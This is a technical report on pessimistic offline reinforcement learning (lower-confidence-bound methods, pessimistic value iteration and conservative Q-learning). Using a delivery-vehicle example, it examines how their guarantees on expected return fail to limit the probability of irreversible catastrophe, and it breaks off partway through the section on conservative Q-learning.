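# Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: what its guarantees on return say about the probability of catastrophe

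## What is pessimistic offline reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions, usually many in a row, to collect as much reward as possible. A program usually learns to do this by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a rule for choosing actions using only a fixed log of past actions and their results. Pessimistic offline methods lower their estimate of the reward from any course of action for which the log holds little evidence.

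These methods are well regarded in large part because of mathematical proofs that, under stated assumptions, the rule a pessimistic method learns earns almost as much on average as some good comparison rule. But the average over many runs can be high even when a few of them end in irreversible damage. This report examines how tightly the proofs limit such damage.

### States, actions and returns

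Theorists model the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the learner takes an action and receives a reward (a single number, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and the world moves to a new state. The move may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery vehicle, the state might be its position and the traffic around it, the action a turn at the next junction, and the reward the payment for a parcel. A policy, written π, assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each possible action.

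An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward collected along the way. Because both the world and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different days. The expected return averages over all the episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight; for short episodes one can set it to 1 and add up the rewards. Policies with different patterns of outcomes can have the same expected return J(π). For example, a policy that earns 0.5 on every episode has the same expected return as one that earns 1 on half its episodes and nothing on the other half.

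Many algorithms work with a finer-grained quantity, the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore compute Q-values by working backwards from the end of an episode, or by applying this recursion repeatedly until the values converge, which is called value iteration.

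*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory by Jiang and Xie (2025), uses a standard device to end episodes. After the last step, the process enters a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. The survey's examples are a patient who completes a course of treatment and a user who ends a conversation with a chatbot. The device applies equally well to a delivery vehicle that crashes. Reaching the customer and crashing both lead to a state with no further reward, so the formalism distinguishes them only by the reward the designer assigned to each.

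### Learning from a log

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, compares the offline problem with two older ones. In online learning, the learner improves the current policy using data that policy gathers by acting in the world. In off-policy learning, the learner trains on stored data from all earlier policies, but each new policy still acts in the world and adds to that data. In offline learning, the dataset comes from a behaviour policy, which may be unknown, and stays fixed during training. The new policy acts in the world only after training ends.

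A typical entry in the log records a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. The "behaviour policy" need not be one consistent rule. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) lets the people who gathered the data choose actions in any way, even adversarially, and requires only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the same environment in which the learned policy will operate.

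Researchers accept this restriction because trials can be expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues give robotics, health care and autonomous driving as examples. Jiang and Xie add that in clinical trials, online teaching and recommendation systems, people are part of the environment. People are hard to simulate accurately, so the trials would have to involve real patients and students, and a learner's choices are most erratic at the start, when it has the least data. But logs often exist already, such as the electronic health records and recordings of human drivers that Jin and colleagues mention.

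The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the log does not show what would have followed from actions that nobody took in a given state, and that an offline learner cannot find out by trying them. An online learner that overrates an action tends to correct the error by trying the action and getting less reward than it expected, whereas an offline learner keeps the error until deployment.

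One way to avoid this difficulty is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action recorded in each state of the log. Cloning makes sense if an expert produced the log, but if the log contains a mixture of good and bad decisions, cloning reproduces the mixture. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by using the recorded rewards to tell good decisions from bad.

### Why the best-looking action fails

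The obvious way to use the rewards, which is to estimate from the log how well each option did and choose the one with the highest estimate, can go wrong even in the simplest case, the multi-armed bandit. A bandit has one state, and each episode consists of one action, or "arm", with an immediate reward.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit in which one good arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Nearly all the pulls in the log are of the good arm. If an inferior arm appears in the log exactly once and happened to give 1, its average in the log is 1, against 1/2 for the good arm, so the naive method selects it. The resulting policy averages 1/4 per episode, half of what the good arm gives.

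One inferior arm, tried once, produces this error one time in four. With ten such arms, each tried once, the chance that at least one of them paid 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, about 94%. More data on the good arm would not help, because its average is already exactly right. Rashidinejad and colleagues show more generally that, for a log of any size from 500 records up, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over nine tenths of the data on average and the naive choice still loses almost 0.3 of expected reward.

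The cause is selection. Each arm's average is a fair estimate of that arm's mean, but the highest of many averages tends to be too high. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with arms whose true means are all 0. The highest average in the log is then just the largest of several random errors, and these errors vary most for the arms with the fewest trials. They call the effect a "spurious correlation" because the choice of arm and the error in its estimate depend on the same data.

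Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, point out that underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good policy is not underestimated, whereas a single large overestimate can be enough to ruin the choice of policy. They expect realistic problems to be close to this bad case, because there are enormously many bad policies and few good ones, and no log is big enough to determine the value of most of them accurately. A policy that ranks first by luck is therefore probably a bad one. Longer episodes make matters worse, because the recursion for Q-values carries an overestimate back to every earlier state from which the overrated action can be reached.

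Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting from each estimate a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations grows, then choosing the option with the highest reduced estimate. The reduced estimate is called a lower confidence bound (LCB) because, with high probability, it lies below the true value. Buckman and colleagues summarize the principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." Suppose the penalty for an arm with n trials is 1/√n, which is the form Rashidinejad and colleagues use, apart from a factor that depends on the number of arms and the desired confidence. If the log contains 400 pulls of the good arm, its reduced estimate is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The lucky arm, pulled once, drops to 1 − 1 = 0, so the method picks the good arm.

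In that maxim, "worse" refers to the environments that are consistent with the log, and the pessimistic method guards against the least favourable of them. Within any one of those environments, it still ranks policies by expected return, which averages over good and bad episodes. Pessimism also cannot supply information that the log lacks, so if the log contains no data on the best arm, the method will not choose it.

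### Where the idea came from

Buckman and colleagues note that algorithms similar to the pessimistic ones already existed in work on safe reinforcement learning and on robust planning, where a planner prepares for a whole set of possible environments. In 2020, several groups applied pessimism to offline learning at about the same time. Jin and colleagues cite two methods from that year that learn a model of the environment and penalise uncertain parts of it, as well as a method that lowers the Q-values, now known as conservative Q-learning. These methods did well in experiments, but the theory that could explain their success was only starting to appear.

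Jin and colleagues supplied a good part of the theory in December 2020 with a pessimistic form of value iteration. Online algorithms often add a bonus to the value of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration; the offline version subtracts the same quantity as a penalty. In March 2021 Rashidinejad and colleagues related the size of the guarantee to how well the data cover the optimal policy, in a framework that includes both expert and exploratory logs. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) credits the pessimism principle, as a piece of theory, to these two groups.

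The theory is well developed for problems with a modest, finite number of states. Chi and colleagues report that a pessimistic value iteration finds a nearly optimal policy from a log that is, up to logarithmic factors, as small as any method could use on the hardest problems, and that this holds at every level of accuracy. The guarantee on return holds even when the log is far too small to estimate reliably how often each outcome follows each action. This is a strength of the result, but it also means that a learner can satisfy the guarantee without an accurate model of the environment.

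The theory is less settled for large problems, where there are too many states to tabulate and the algorithm has to approximate Q-values with some family of functions. The guarantees then depend on assumptions about how well that family fits. According to Jiang and Xie, the main gain from pessimism in this setting is that the learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, whereas the standard proofs without pessimism need data that cover every policy under consideration.

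### The suboptimality gap and the probability of catastrophe

In all of this work, success means a high expected return. The usual yardstick is the suboptimality gap, the shortfall of the learned policy π̂ against the best policy π* (or against some other comparison policy):

suboptimality gap = J(π*) − J(π̂)

A different log from the same source could have led to a different learned policy and a different gap.

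A catastrophe, as the word will be used from here on, is an event within an episode that nobody can undo, such as the destruction of the vehicle. The catastrophe probability of a policy is the chance that one episode contains such an event:

p(π) = Pr_π(the episode contains a catastrophe)

The suboptimality gap is a difference between two averages of reward. The catastrophe probability p(π) is the average of a different quantity, which equals 1 in episodes with a catastrophe and 0 in the others. That quantity does not appear in the definition of J(π), so any link between the gap and p(π) has to come from how the designer set the rewards.

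We use a small example throughout. A delivery vehicle starts each episode at a depot, in working order, and makes one trip by one of two routes. The main road always gives a return of 0.90. The shortcut gives 0.92 when the vehicle arrives, but on 3% of trips an accident destroys the vehicle and the return is 0. The shortcut's expected return is therefore 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.8924, which is 0.0076 less than the main road's. The log contains 100 trips on each route.

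| Policy | Expected return J(π) | Suboptimality gap | Catastrophe probability p(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 0.9000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the shortcut | 0.8924 | 0.0076 | 0.03 |
| Each route half the time (the behaviour policy) | 0.8962 | 0.0038 | 0.015 |

This is a bandit like the one above, with one decision per episode and two possible actions, except that the log covers both arms equally well and their means differ only slightly. The learner doesn't see the figures in the table and must estimate them from the 200 recorded trips. A hundred trips on the shortcut will include three wrecks on average, but a log with one or five would not be unusual.

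## What does a lower-confidence-bound guarantee say, and how is it proved?

The simplest pessimistic algorithm with a proof behind it handles the bandit, where an episode consists of a single choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the actions in the log are independent random draws from some fixed distribution μ. For each action a, the algorithm counts the trials N(a), averages the recorded rewards to get r̂(a), and computes a penalty

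b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here |A| is the number of actions, the logarithm is natural, and δ is the failure probability the user allows. The algorithm picks the action with the highest score r̂(a) − b(a). An action that never occurs in the log gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores −1.

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If n independent rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting that chance equal to δ/|A| and solving for t gives b(a). There are |A| averages that could miss, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

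r̂(a) − b(a) ≤ r(a) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) for every action a.

The true mean reward of an action, r(a), is already an average over episodes. For the shortcut in the delivery example, r(a) is 0.8924. That average includes the wrecks, and it is the only quantity the algorithm estimates about the route.

With two routes, 100 trips on each and δ = 0.05, the penalty is √(log 80 / 200) ≈ 0.148 per route. The main road scores 0.900 − 0.148 = 0.752. If the log contains exactly three wrecks, the shortcut scores 0.8924 − 0.148 ≈ 0.744, and the algorithm picks the main road. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible rewards and the number of trials, so the two penalties are equal even though the main road's reward was 0.90 on all 100 trips. Since the penalties cancel, the algorithm makes the same choice as a naive learner, which picks the route with the higher recorded average.

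### Why only the best action's uncertainty counts

The proof takes three steps. Suppose the double inequality above holds, and let a* be the best action and â the one the algorithm picks.

1. The score of the chosen action lies below its true mean: r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â).
2. The algorithm picked the highest score, so r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*).
3. The average for the best action is at most b(a*) too low, so its score is at least r(a*) − 2b(a*).

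Putting these together gives

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] ≤ 2b(a*)

The middle expression is the true value of the best action minus its pessimistic estimate. It doesn't involve the chosen action â, so the bound on the loss depends on how well the log documents a*, however poorly it covers the other actions. Adding actions raises the penalty slightly, through the logarithm of |A|. In the delivery example, 2b(a*) is about 0.296.

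That figure uses the actual number of trials of the best action, which depends on the luck of the draw. To state the bound in advance, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the coverage coefficient C*. In a bandit the best policy always takes a*, so C* is simply 1/μ(a*), and a log that draws the best action half the time has C* = 2. If N, the total number of records, is at least 8C* log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the log contains at least half the expected number of trials of a*. Allowing δ for this and δ for the averages, the gap satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

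r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2√( C* log(2|A|/δ) / N )

The example has C* = 2 and N = 200 trips, more than the 48 that the condition on N requires. The guarantee therefore certifies a gap of at most 2√(2 × 4.382 / 200) ≈ 0.42, with probability at least 90%. This bound exceeds 0.296 because it also covers logs with as few as 50 trips on the better route. The 90% refers to the draw of the log, not to trips after deployment, as the section on the confidence level explains.

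A certified gap of 0.42 doesn't constrain the choice of route, because the two expected returns differ by only 0.0076. The bound is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data, and reducing it to 0.0076 takes about 607,000 trips. Half of those trips would use the shortcut, and about 9,100 of them would end in a wreck.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also give the result as an average over logs. They set δ to 1/N, and since a gap can never exceed 1, the unlucky logs add at most 2/N to the average. The gap for any one log is already a difference between two means over episodes, and the theorem then averages that gap over all the logs the learner might have received.

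The argument does not need a* to be optimal. Any action, or in larger problems any policy, can take its place, and the bound then uses the coverage of that policy. Buckman and colleagues prove a general inequality that makes this trade explicit. Let f(π) be the true value of a policy and f̂(π) the estimate a learner maximises. If π* maximises f and π̂ maximises f̂, then

f(π*) − f(π̂) ≤ min over π of { [f(π*) − f(π)] + [f(π) − f̂(π)] } + max over π of [f̂(π) − f(π)]

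The last term is the largest overestimate of any policy. When every estimate is a valid lower bound, that term is at most zero, and choosing π = π* in the first term gives the three-step result. Another choice of π may give a smaller bound. Suppose the log contains two runs of the best route and 10,000 runs of a route that is 0.01 worse. With the same δ and two routes, the penalty on the best route is about 1.05, so setting π to that route gives no useful bound. Setting π to the other route gives a bound of 0.01 + 2 × 0.015, or about 0.04.

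Buckman and colleagues also analyse partial pessimism, which multiplies the penalty by a factor α between 0 and 1. In the resulting bound, the uncertainty of the comparison policy has weight 1 + α, and the largest uncertainty of any policy has weight 1 − α. At α = 0 this is the bound for a naive learner, and it is small only if the log is informative about every policy. At α = 1 the largest uncertainty disappears from the bound, but the weight on the comparison policy's uncertainty doubles. They expect the best α to lie between these extremes in general.

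Many practical methods instead penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the log. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to using a very crude measure of uncertainty that does not shrink as the data accumulate, so such a method may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. In all of these results f(π) is the expected return, so they concern an average over episodes.

### From one decision to many

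In a longer episode, the value of an action depends on what happens in later states, and the learner has only estimates for those. Jin and colleagues deal with this in pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). Their episodes have H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so a return can be as high as H. If V gives a value to each state at step h + 1, the correct value of taking action a in state x at step h is

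(B_h V)(x, a) = E[ r_h + V(s_{h+1}) | s_h = x, a_h = a ]

This is the Bellman operator, and the expectation runs over the immediate reward and the next state. The learner doesn't know the probabilities involved, so it works with an estimate B̂_h V computed from the log. An uncertainty quantifier is a function Γ_h(x, a) that bounds the error of this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ over logs, the estimate must lie within Γ_h(x, a) of the correct value for every state, action and step at once. Γ_h takes over the role of b(a). PEVI runs as follows:

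1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. Start with step H. From the log, compute the estimate B̂_h V̂_{h+1} and the uncertainty Γ_h for each state and action.
3. Subtract Γ_h from the estimate.
4. Clip the result so that it lies between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps could pay. Call this Q̂_h.
5. In each state, let the policy take the action with the highest Q̂_h.
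6. Record the Q̂_h of that action as the state's value V̂_h, move back one step, and repeat from line 2 until step 1 is done.

Line 2 averages over what can happen next. Suppose the shortcut leads to a state "arrived", worth 0.92, with probability 0.97, and otherwise to a state "wrecked", worth 0. With accurate data, line 2 averages the two values to 0.8924, and the algorithm passes only this average, minus the penalty, back to earlier steps. In a long episode, it averages this way at every step.

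When Γ_h is large enough, Line 4 gives an action without data a score of 0. An action that is certain to destroy the vehicle at once also has a true value of 0, the lowest possible return on this scale. PEVI therefore rates an unknown action as no better than a certain wreck. This leads it to avoid unknown actions whenever a well-documented action has a positive score. But the scale cannot represent an outcome worse than earning nothing, such as a wreck that injures someone.

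The proof begins by measuring how far each score falls short of the correct one-step value:

ι_h(x, a) = (B_h V̂_{h+1})(x, a) − Q̂_h(x, a)

Jin and colleagues show that, for a given starting state, the suboptimality gap of any policy derived from such scores is exactly the sum of three terms, each summed over the H steps and averaged over episodes.

- Spurious correlation, the selection effect that misleads the naive bandit learner, is −Σ E_π̂[ι_h], where the average runs over episodes of the learned policy. It is large when that policy heads for states and actions whose scores are too high.
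- Intrinsic uncertainty is Σ E_π*[ι_h], with the average over episodes of the optimal policy. The optimal policy belongs to the environment and does not depend on the log, so it has no tendency to seek out errors.
- Optimisation error is the amount by which the optimal policy's actions outscore the learned policy's actions on Q̂_h, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. It is zero or negative here, because line 5 picks the highest score in every state.

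When the uncertainty quantifier holds, the estimate lies within Γ_h of the correct value, and line 3 then subtracts Γ_h. The score is therefore never too high and at most 2Γ_h too low, so 0 ≤ ι_h ≤ 2Γ_h. The spurious correlation cannot be positive, and what remains is the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

With a single step and a single state, this is the bandit bound 2b(a*). The right-hand side depends only on the data along the optimal policy's path, even though the learner does not know that path. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property. Bad decisions in the log do no harm if it also contains enough good ones, and the learned policy can do much better than whoever produced the log.

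The expectation on the right-hand side weights each uncertainty by how often the optimal policy encounters it. Suppose the optimal policy crosses a mountain pass in one episode out of a thousand, on the last step, and the log contains no data on the pass, so Γ_h is 1 there. The pass adds 2 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.002 to the bound, whatever the learned policy would do on it. Missing data on a situation the optimal policy rarely encounters therefore adds little to the bound, even if a wrong action there would be fatal.

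Rashidinejad and colleagues treat rare states similarly in their proofs. For bandits with several possible starting states, they set aside the states in which the optimal action never occurs in the log, because the log gives "absolutely no basis" for finding the right action there. They then bound the total loss from these states by a multiple of C*S/N, where S is the number of states. With enough data this total is small, but only because those states are collectively rare.

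To turn the theorem into a rate, one needs a concrete Γ_h. Jin and colleagues construct one for linear Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear functions of d known features φ(x, a). The learner fits the values by regression, and the penalty is

Γ_h(x, a) = β √( φ(x, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(x, a) )

The matrix Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over all records for step h, plus the identity matrix, so the penalty is large for an action whose features point in a direction that few records share. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(N_h(x, a) + 1), with the visit count under the root as in the bandit. The factor β is proportional to dH, up to the square root of a logarithm. If the K episodes in the log cover the optimal policy well, the gap is at most a constant times d^{3/2} H² / √K, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem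 doesn't specify the constant, so it can't certify a figure like the 0.42 above.

Value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB), the corresponding method of Rashidinejad and colleagues, covers discounted problems without a fixed last step. At each update it subtracts a penalty of V_max √(L/m), where V_max = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value, m is the number of visits in that update's batch of data, and L is 2000 times a logarithm. Even with two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty exceeds the largest possible value until a state-action pair has more than 11,000 visits in a single batch. Proofs of this kind establish how fast the gap shrinks as data accumulate, but they aren't designed to give a useful guarantee for a dataset of ordinary size.

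### How fast the gap shrinks

In problems with several states, C* is the largest value of d*(s, a)/μ(s, a), where d*(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on the pair (s, a), averaged over its episodes, and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the log. C* equals 1 if the optimal policy produced the log, and it is infinite if the optimal policy ever uses a pair that the log cannot contain. Pairs that only other policies visit do not raise it.

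Rashidinejad and colleagues compare their methods' performance with the best any method could achieve. The table gives the gap averaged over logged datasets, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bounds are minimax, meaning that for any learning method, some problem with the given C* makes the average gap at least this large.

| Problem | Upper bound for the LCB method | Lower bound for any method |
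|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Bandit, C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | falls exponentially with N |
| One decision, at least two starting states | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Many steps, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |
| Many steps, larger C* | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

The usual rate is 1/√N, but the table shows a faster rate of 1/N for logs that come almost entirely from an expert. In such a log, the expert's action in each state has been tried far more often than the others, so its penalty is much smaller and the LCB method picks it even if the true values are close. The remaining errors arise in states that don't appear in the log, and the combined probability of those states shrinks as 1/N. The method reaches this rate without any input indicating that the log came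 from an expert.

Bandits are an exception. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, picking the most frequent action gives an error that falls exponentially with N. The LCB method does not match this, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of its penalty is optimal both for such logs and for less expert ones. With more than one state, however, picking the most frequent action can leave a loss of C* − 1 even with unlimited data, because the mistakes in the log can be concentrated in a few states.

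The lower bounds rest on pairs of problems that are hard to tell apart. For bandits with C* ≥ 2, one action has mean reward 1/2 and the other slightly more or slightly less than 1/2, and the second action makes up only a fraction 1/C* of the log. If the difference is about √(C*/N), the log contains too little data to determine its sign reliably, so any learner will sometimes choose the wrong action. Jin and colleagues use a problem with three states for the linear setting. The action taken at the first step leads, with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, to a state with reward 1 at every later step, and otherwise to one with reward 0. The learner must find out which action is more likely to lead to the state with reward 1. The resulting lower bound matches the PEVI bound except for constants and the factor β.

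These results justify calling pessimism minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case guarantee on the average gap. The gap is again measured in expected return, so a learner that gave up 0.01 of return to avoid a 3% chance of a wreck would count as worse than one that accepted the chance.

### Bounds that depend on the variance

Hoeffding-type penalties treat an action with a constant reward like one with a wildly varying reward. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace them with a penalty that depends on the spread observed in the log. Its leading term is proportional to √(Var/n), where n is the number of visits to the state-action pair and Var is the estimated variance of the reward plus the value of the next state. A smaller term, proportional to H/n, corrects for the error in the variance estimate itself.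 For a log of n episodes, the gap is then of order

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d*_h(s, a) √( Var(r_h + V*_{h+1}) / d^μ_h(s, a) ) × √(1/n)

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. Here d*_h and d^μ_h are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the behaviour policy are at (s, a) at step h, and V*_{h+1} is the optimal value of the next state. The result needs only that the behaviour policy sometimes visits every pair that some optimal policy visits. Yin and Wang also prove a nearly matching lower bound for individual problems, which is more demanding than a lower bound for the worst problem in a family. When nothing in the environment is random, the leading term vanishes, and the gap shrinks as 1/n.

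The variance in this bound is that of the optimal policy. In the delivery example, the optimal policy takes the main road, which always yields 0.90, so the leading term is zero. This does not determine how much the learned policy's returns vary.

The variance-aware penalty measures only how uncertain the estimate of the mean is, so it is not a form of risk aversion, even though the shortcut's occasional wrecks can increase it. The standard deviation of the shortcut's return is about 0.157, against 0 for the main road, so the penalty's leading term is larger for the shortcut if the log contains a wreck. With 10,000 times as many trips, that term would be 100 times smaller, while the chance of a wreck would still be 3%. If the shortcut's return on arrival were 0.96 instead of 0.92, its mean return would be 0.9312, and the method would become increasingly certain to choose it over the main road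 as the data grew.

For problems with a modest number of states, pessimistic value iteration leaves little room for improvement. In 2021 Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that VI-LCB is optimal for every C*, but they had checked only a variant on a small three-step problem. The later result mentioned earlier, from the survey by Chi and colleagues, shows that a form of pessimistic value iteration comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible use of the data.

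*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies logs that contain only one number per episode, such as a final score, instead of a reward for every step. If that number equals the total reward on average, a pessimistic method still works. Its gap is of order H²√(C*/n) for n episodes, and a lower bound shows that no method can improve on the dependence on H and n. Reaching a given gap takes a factor of H more episodes than with step-by-step rewards (H⁴ instead of H³). The proof of the lower bound uses a problem with deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the extra factor does not come from having to learn how the environment behaves.

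This holds as long as the aim is to maximise expected total reward. Ren and Xie also consider an all-success aim, in which an episode counts as 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Avoiding catastrophe throughout an episode has this form if the state and action determine whether a step goes wrong. Ren and Xie prove that if the log records only whether the whole episode succeeded, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H episodes to do better than trivially, even with deterministic transitions and good coverage of the best policy. The result does not apply to logs that show which step failed. They also identify conditions on how the steps combine under which the required number of episodes grows only polynomially with H.

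## What does conservative Q-learning guarantee?

The penalties described so far require a count of how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, or a matrix that serves the same purpose. Counts are of little use when a neural network estimates Q-values from camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. A network's uncertainty can be measured in other ways, but offline learning needs very accurate measurements, and Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods that rely on such measurements had generally performed poorly. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), needs no measure of uncertainty. It changes the network's training objective to give low Q-values to actions that the policy favours but the log rarely contains. The change takes about 20 lines of code on top of a standard algorithm.

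### Pushing Q-values down and up

An ordinary algorithm evaluates a policy π by applying the recursion for Q-values in rounds. In each round it computes a target for every record from the current Q-values, then adjusts Q to minimize the average squared difference from the targets, called the Bellman error. Overestimates arise because the targets average over the actions π would choose next, some of which may be missing from the log.

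CQL adds a term to the Bellman error. In the simpler of its two versions, one chooses a distribution μ(a|s) over the actions in each state, and each round of training solves

Q̂ₖ₊₁ = argmin_Q  α E_{s∼D, a∼μ}[ Q(s, a) ] + ½ E_{s,a∼D}[ (Q(s, a) − B̂^π Q̂ₖ(s, a))² ]  (1)

Here D is the log and B̂^π Q̂ₖ is the target computed from the previous round. The first term is the average Q-value of actions drawn from μ, so minimising the sum pushes those Q-values down. The weight α sets how hard it pushes; it has nothing to do with the factor α for partial pessimism in the previous section. The second version also pushes Q-values up for the actions in the log:

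Q̂ₖ₊₁ = argmin_Q  α ( E_{s∼D, a∼μ}[ Q(s, a) ] − E_{s∼D, a∼π̂_β}[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ E_{s,a,s′∼D}[ (Q(s, a) − B̂^π Q̂ₖ(s, a))² ]  (2)

π̂_β is the empirical behaviour policy, meaning each action's share of the records for a state. To evaluate a policy π, Kumar and colleagues set μ = π.

If the Q-values sit in a table where each entry can change independently, one can solve (2) by hand. In a given state, the terms that involve Q(s, a) are, up to a common factor,

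α (μ − π̂_β) Q + ½ π̂_β (Q − target)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives α(μ − π̂_β) + π̂_β(Q − target) = 0, and therefore

Q̂(s, a) = target − α ( μ(a|s)/π̂_β(a|s) − 1 )

In a problem with one decision and accurate data, the target is the action's true value, so the error in the learned value is −α(μ/π̂_β − 1). In longer episodes, the targets also include errors from later steps. The same calculation for (1) gives a learned value equal to the target minus αμ/π̂_β, which is never above the target.

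The shift in (2) depends only on how often μ chooses the action and how often the action appears in the log, not on what happened afterward. If the action is more frequent in the log than under μ, the ratio is below 1 and the estimate goes up.

### A lower bound for every action, or only for the average

Suppose that in a state with two actions, the data policy chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy under evaluation chooses each with probability 0.5.

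| | Common action | Rare action | Average over the policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the log | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Share under the policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Error under (1) | −0.625α | −2.5α | −1.5625α |
| Error under (2) | +0.375α | −1.5α | −0.5625α |

Under (1), both estimates are too low. Under (2), the estimate for the common action is too high by 0.375α and the estimate for the rare action is too low by 1.5α. The average of the two, weighted by the policy, is still too low, but by much less than under (1).

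Kumar and colleagues prove both patterns in general. Write G_π[x] for the discounted total of a quantity x over the current step and all later ones, averaged over episodes of π. For version (1), Theorem 3.1 holds with probability at least 1 − δ over logs, for every state in the log and every action:

Q̂^π(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − α G_π[ μ/π̂_β ](s, a) + G_π[ C R_max / ((1 − γ)√n) ](s, a)

R_max is the largest absolute reward, n is the number of records of the state-action pair, and C is a constant that depends on δ and on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. The last term allows for sampling error. If α is large enough to outweigh it, every Q-value is a lower bound, like the scores in value iteration with lower confidence bounds.

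For version (2) with μ = π, Theorem 3.2 bounds only V̂^π(s), the average of Q̂^π(s, a) over the actions π takes in the state:

V̂^π(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α G_π[ D_CQL ](s) + G_π[ C R_max / ((1 − γ)√n) ](s)

where n now counts records of the state, and

D_CQL(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) ( π(a|s)/π̂_β(a|s) − 1 ) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − π̂_β(a|s))² / π̂_β(a|s)

The second form is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero only if the policy matches the log. In the two-action case it equals 0.5625, the figure in the last row of the table.

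Kumar and colleagues prefer the second bound because it is tighter and an algorithm that evaluates a policy needs the policy's value more than each action's value. They also prove that the upward push has to follow the log's distribution, since under any other distribution the method could overestimate some policy's value.

The weaker bound matters if the common action is the dangerous one. Suppose drivers in the log took the shortcut on 80% of trips and the main road on 20%, the recorded averages match the true ones, and α = 0.1. For a policy that uses each route half the time, CQL estimates the main road at 0.900 − 0.150 = 0.750 and the shortcut at 0.8924 + 0.0375 = 0.9299. The wrecks in the data lowered the shortcut's target to 0.8924, but the 0.0375 that CQL adds raises the estimate above 0.92, the return on a trip without an accident. The policy's average estimate is 0.840, below the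 true 0.896, so Theorem 3.2 holds.

With 200 trips in these proportions, a lower-confidence-bound method would also rank the shortcut first, because it has only 40 trips on the main road. But its score for the shortcut, about 0.775, would be a valid lower bound on the shortcut's expected return.

### What the policy moves towards

In full CQL, the policy changes along with the Q-values. Kumar and colleagues mostly let μ choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q̂), so the term that lowers Q-values becomes a penalty on their soft maximum in each state. Training then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

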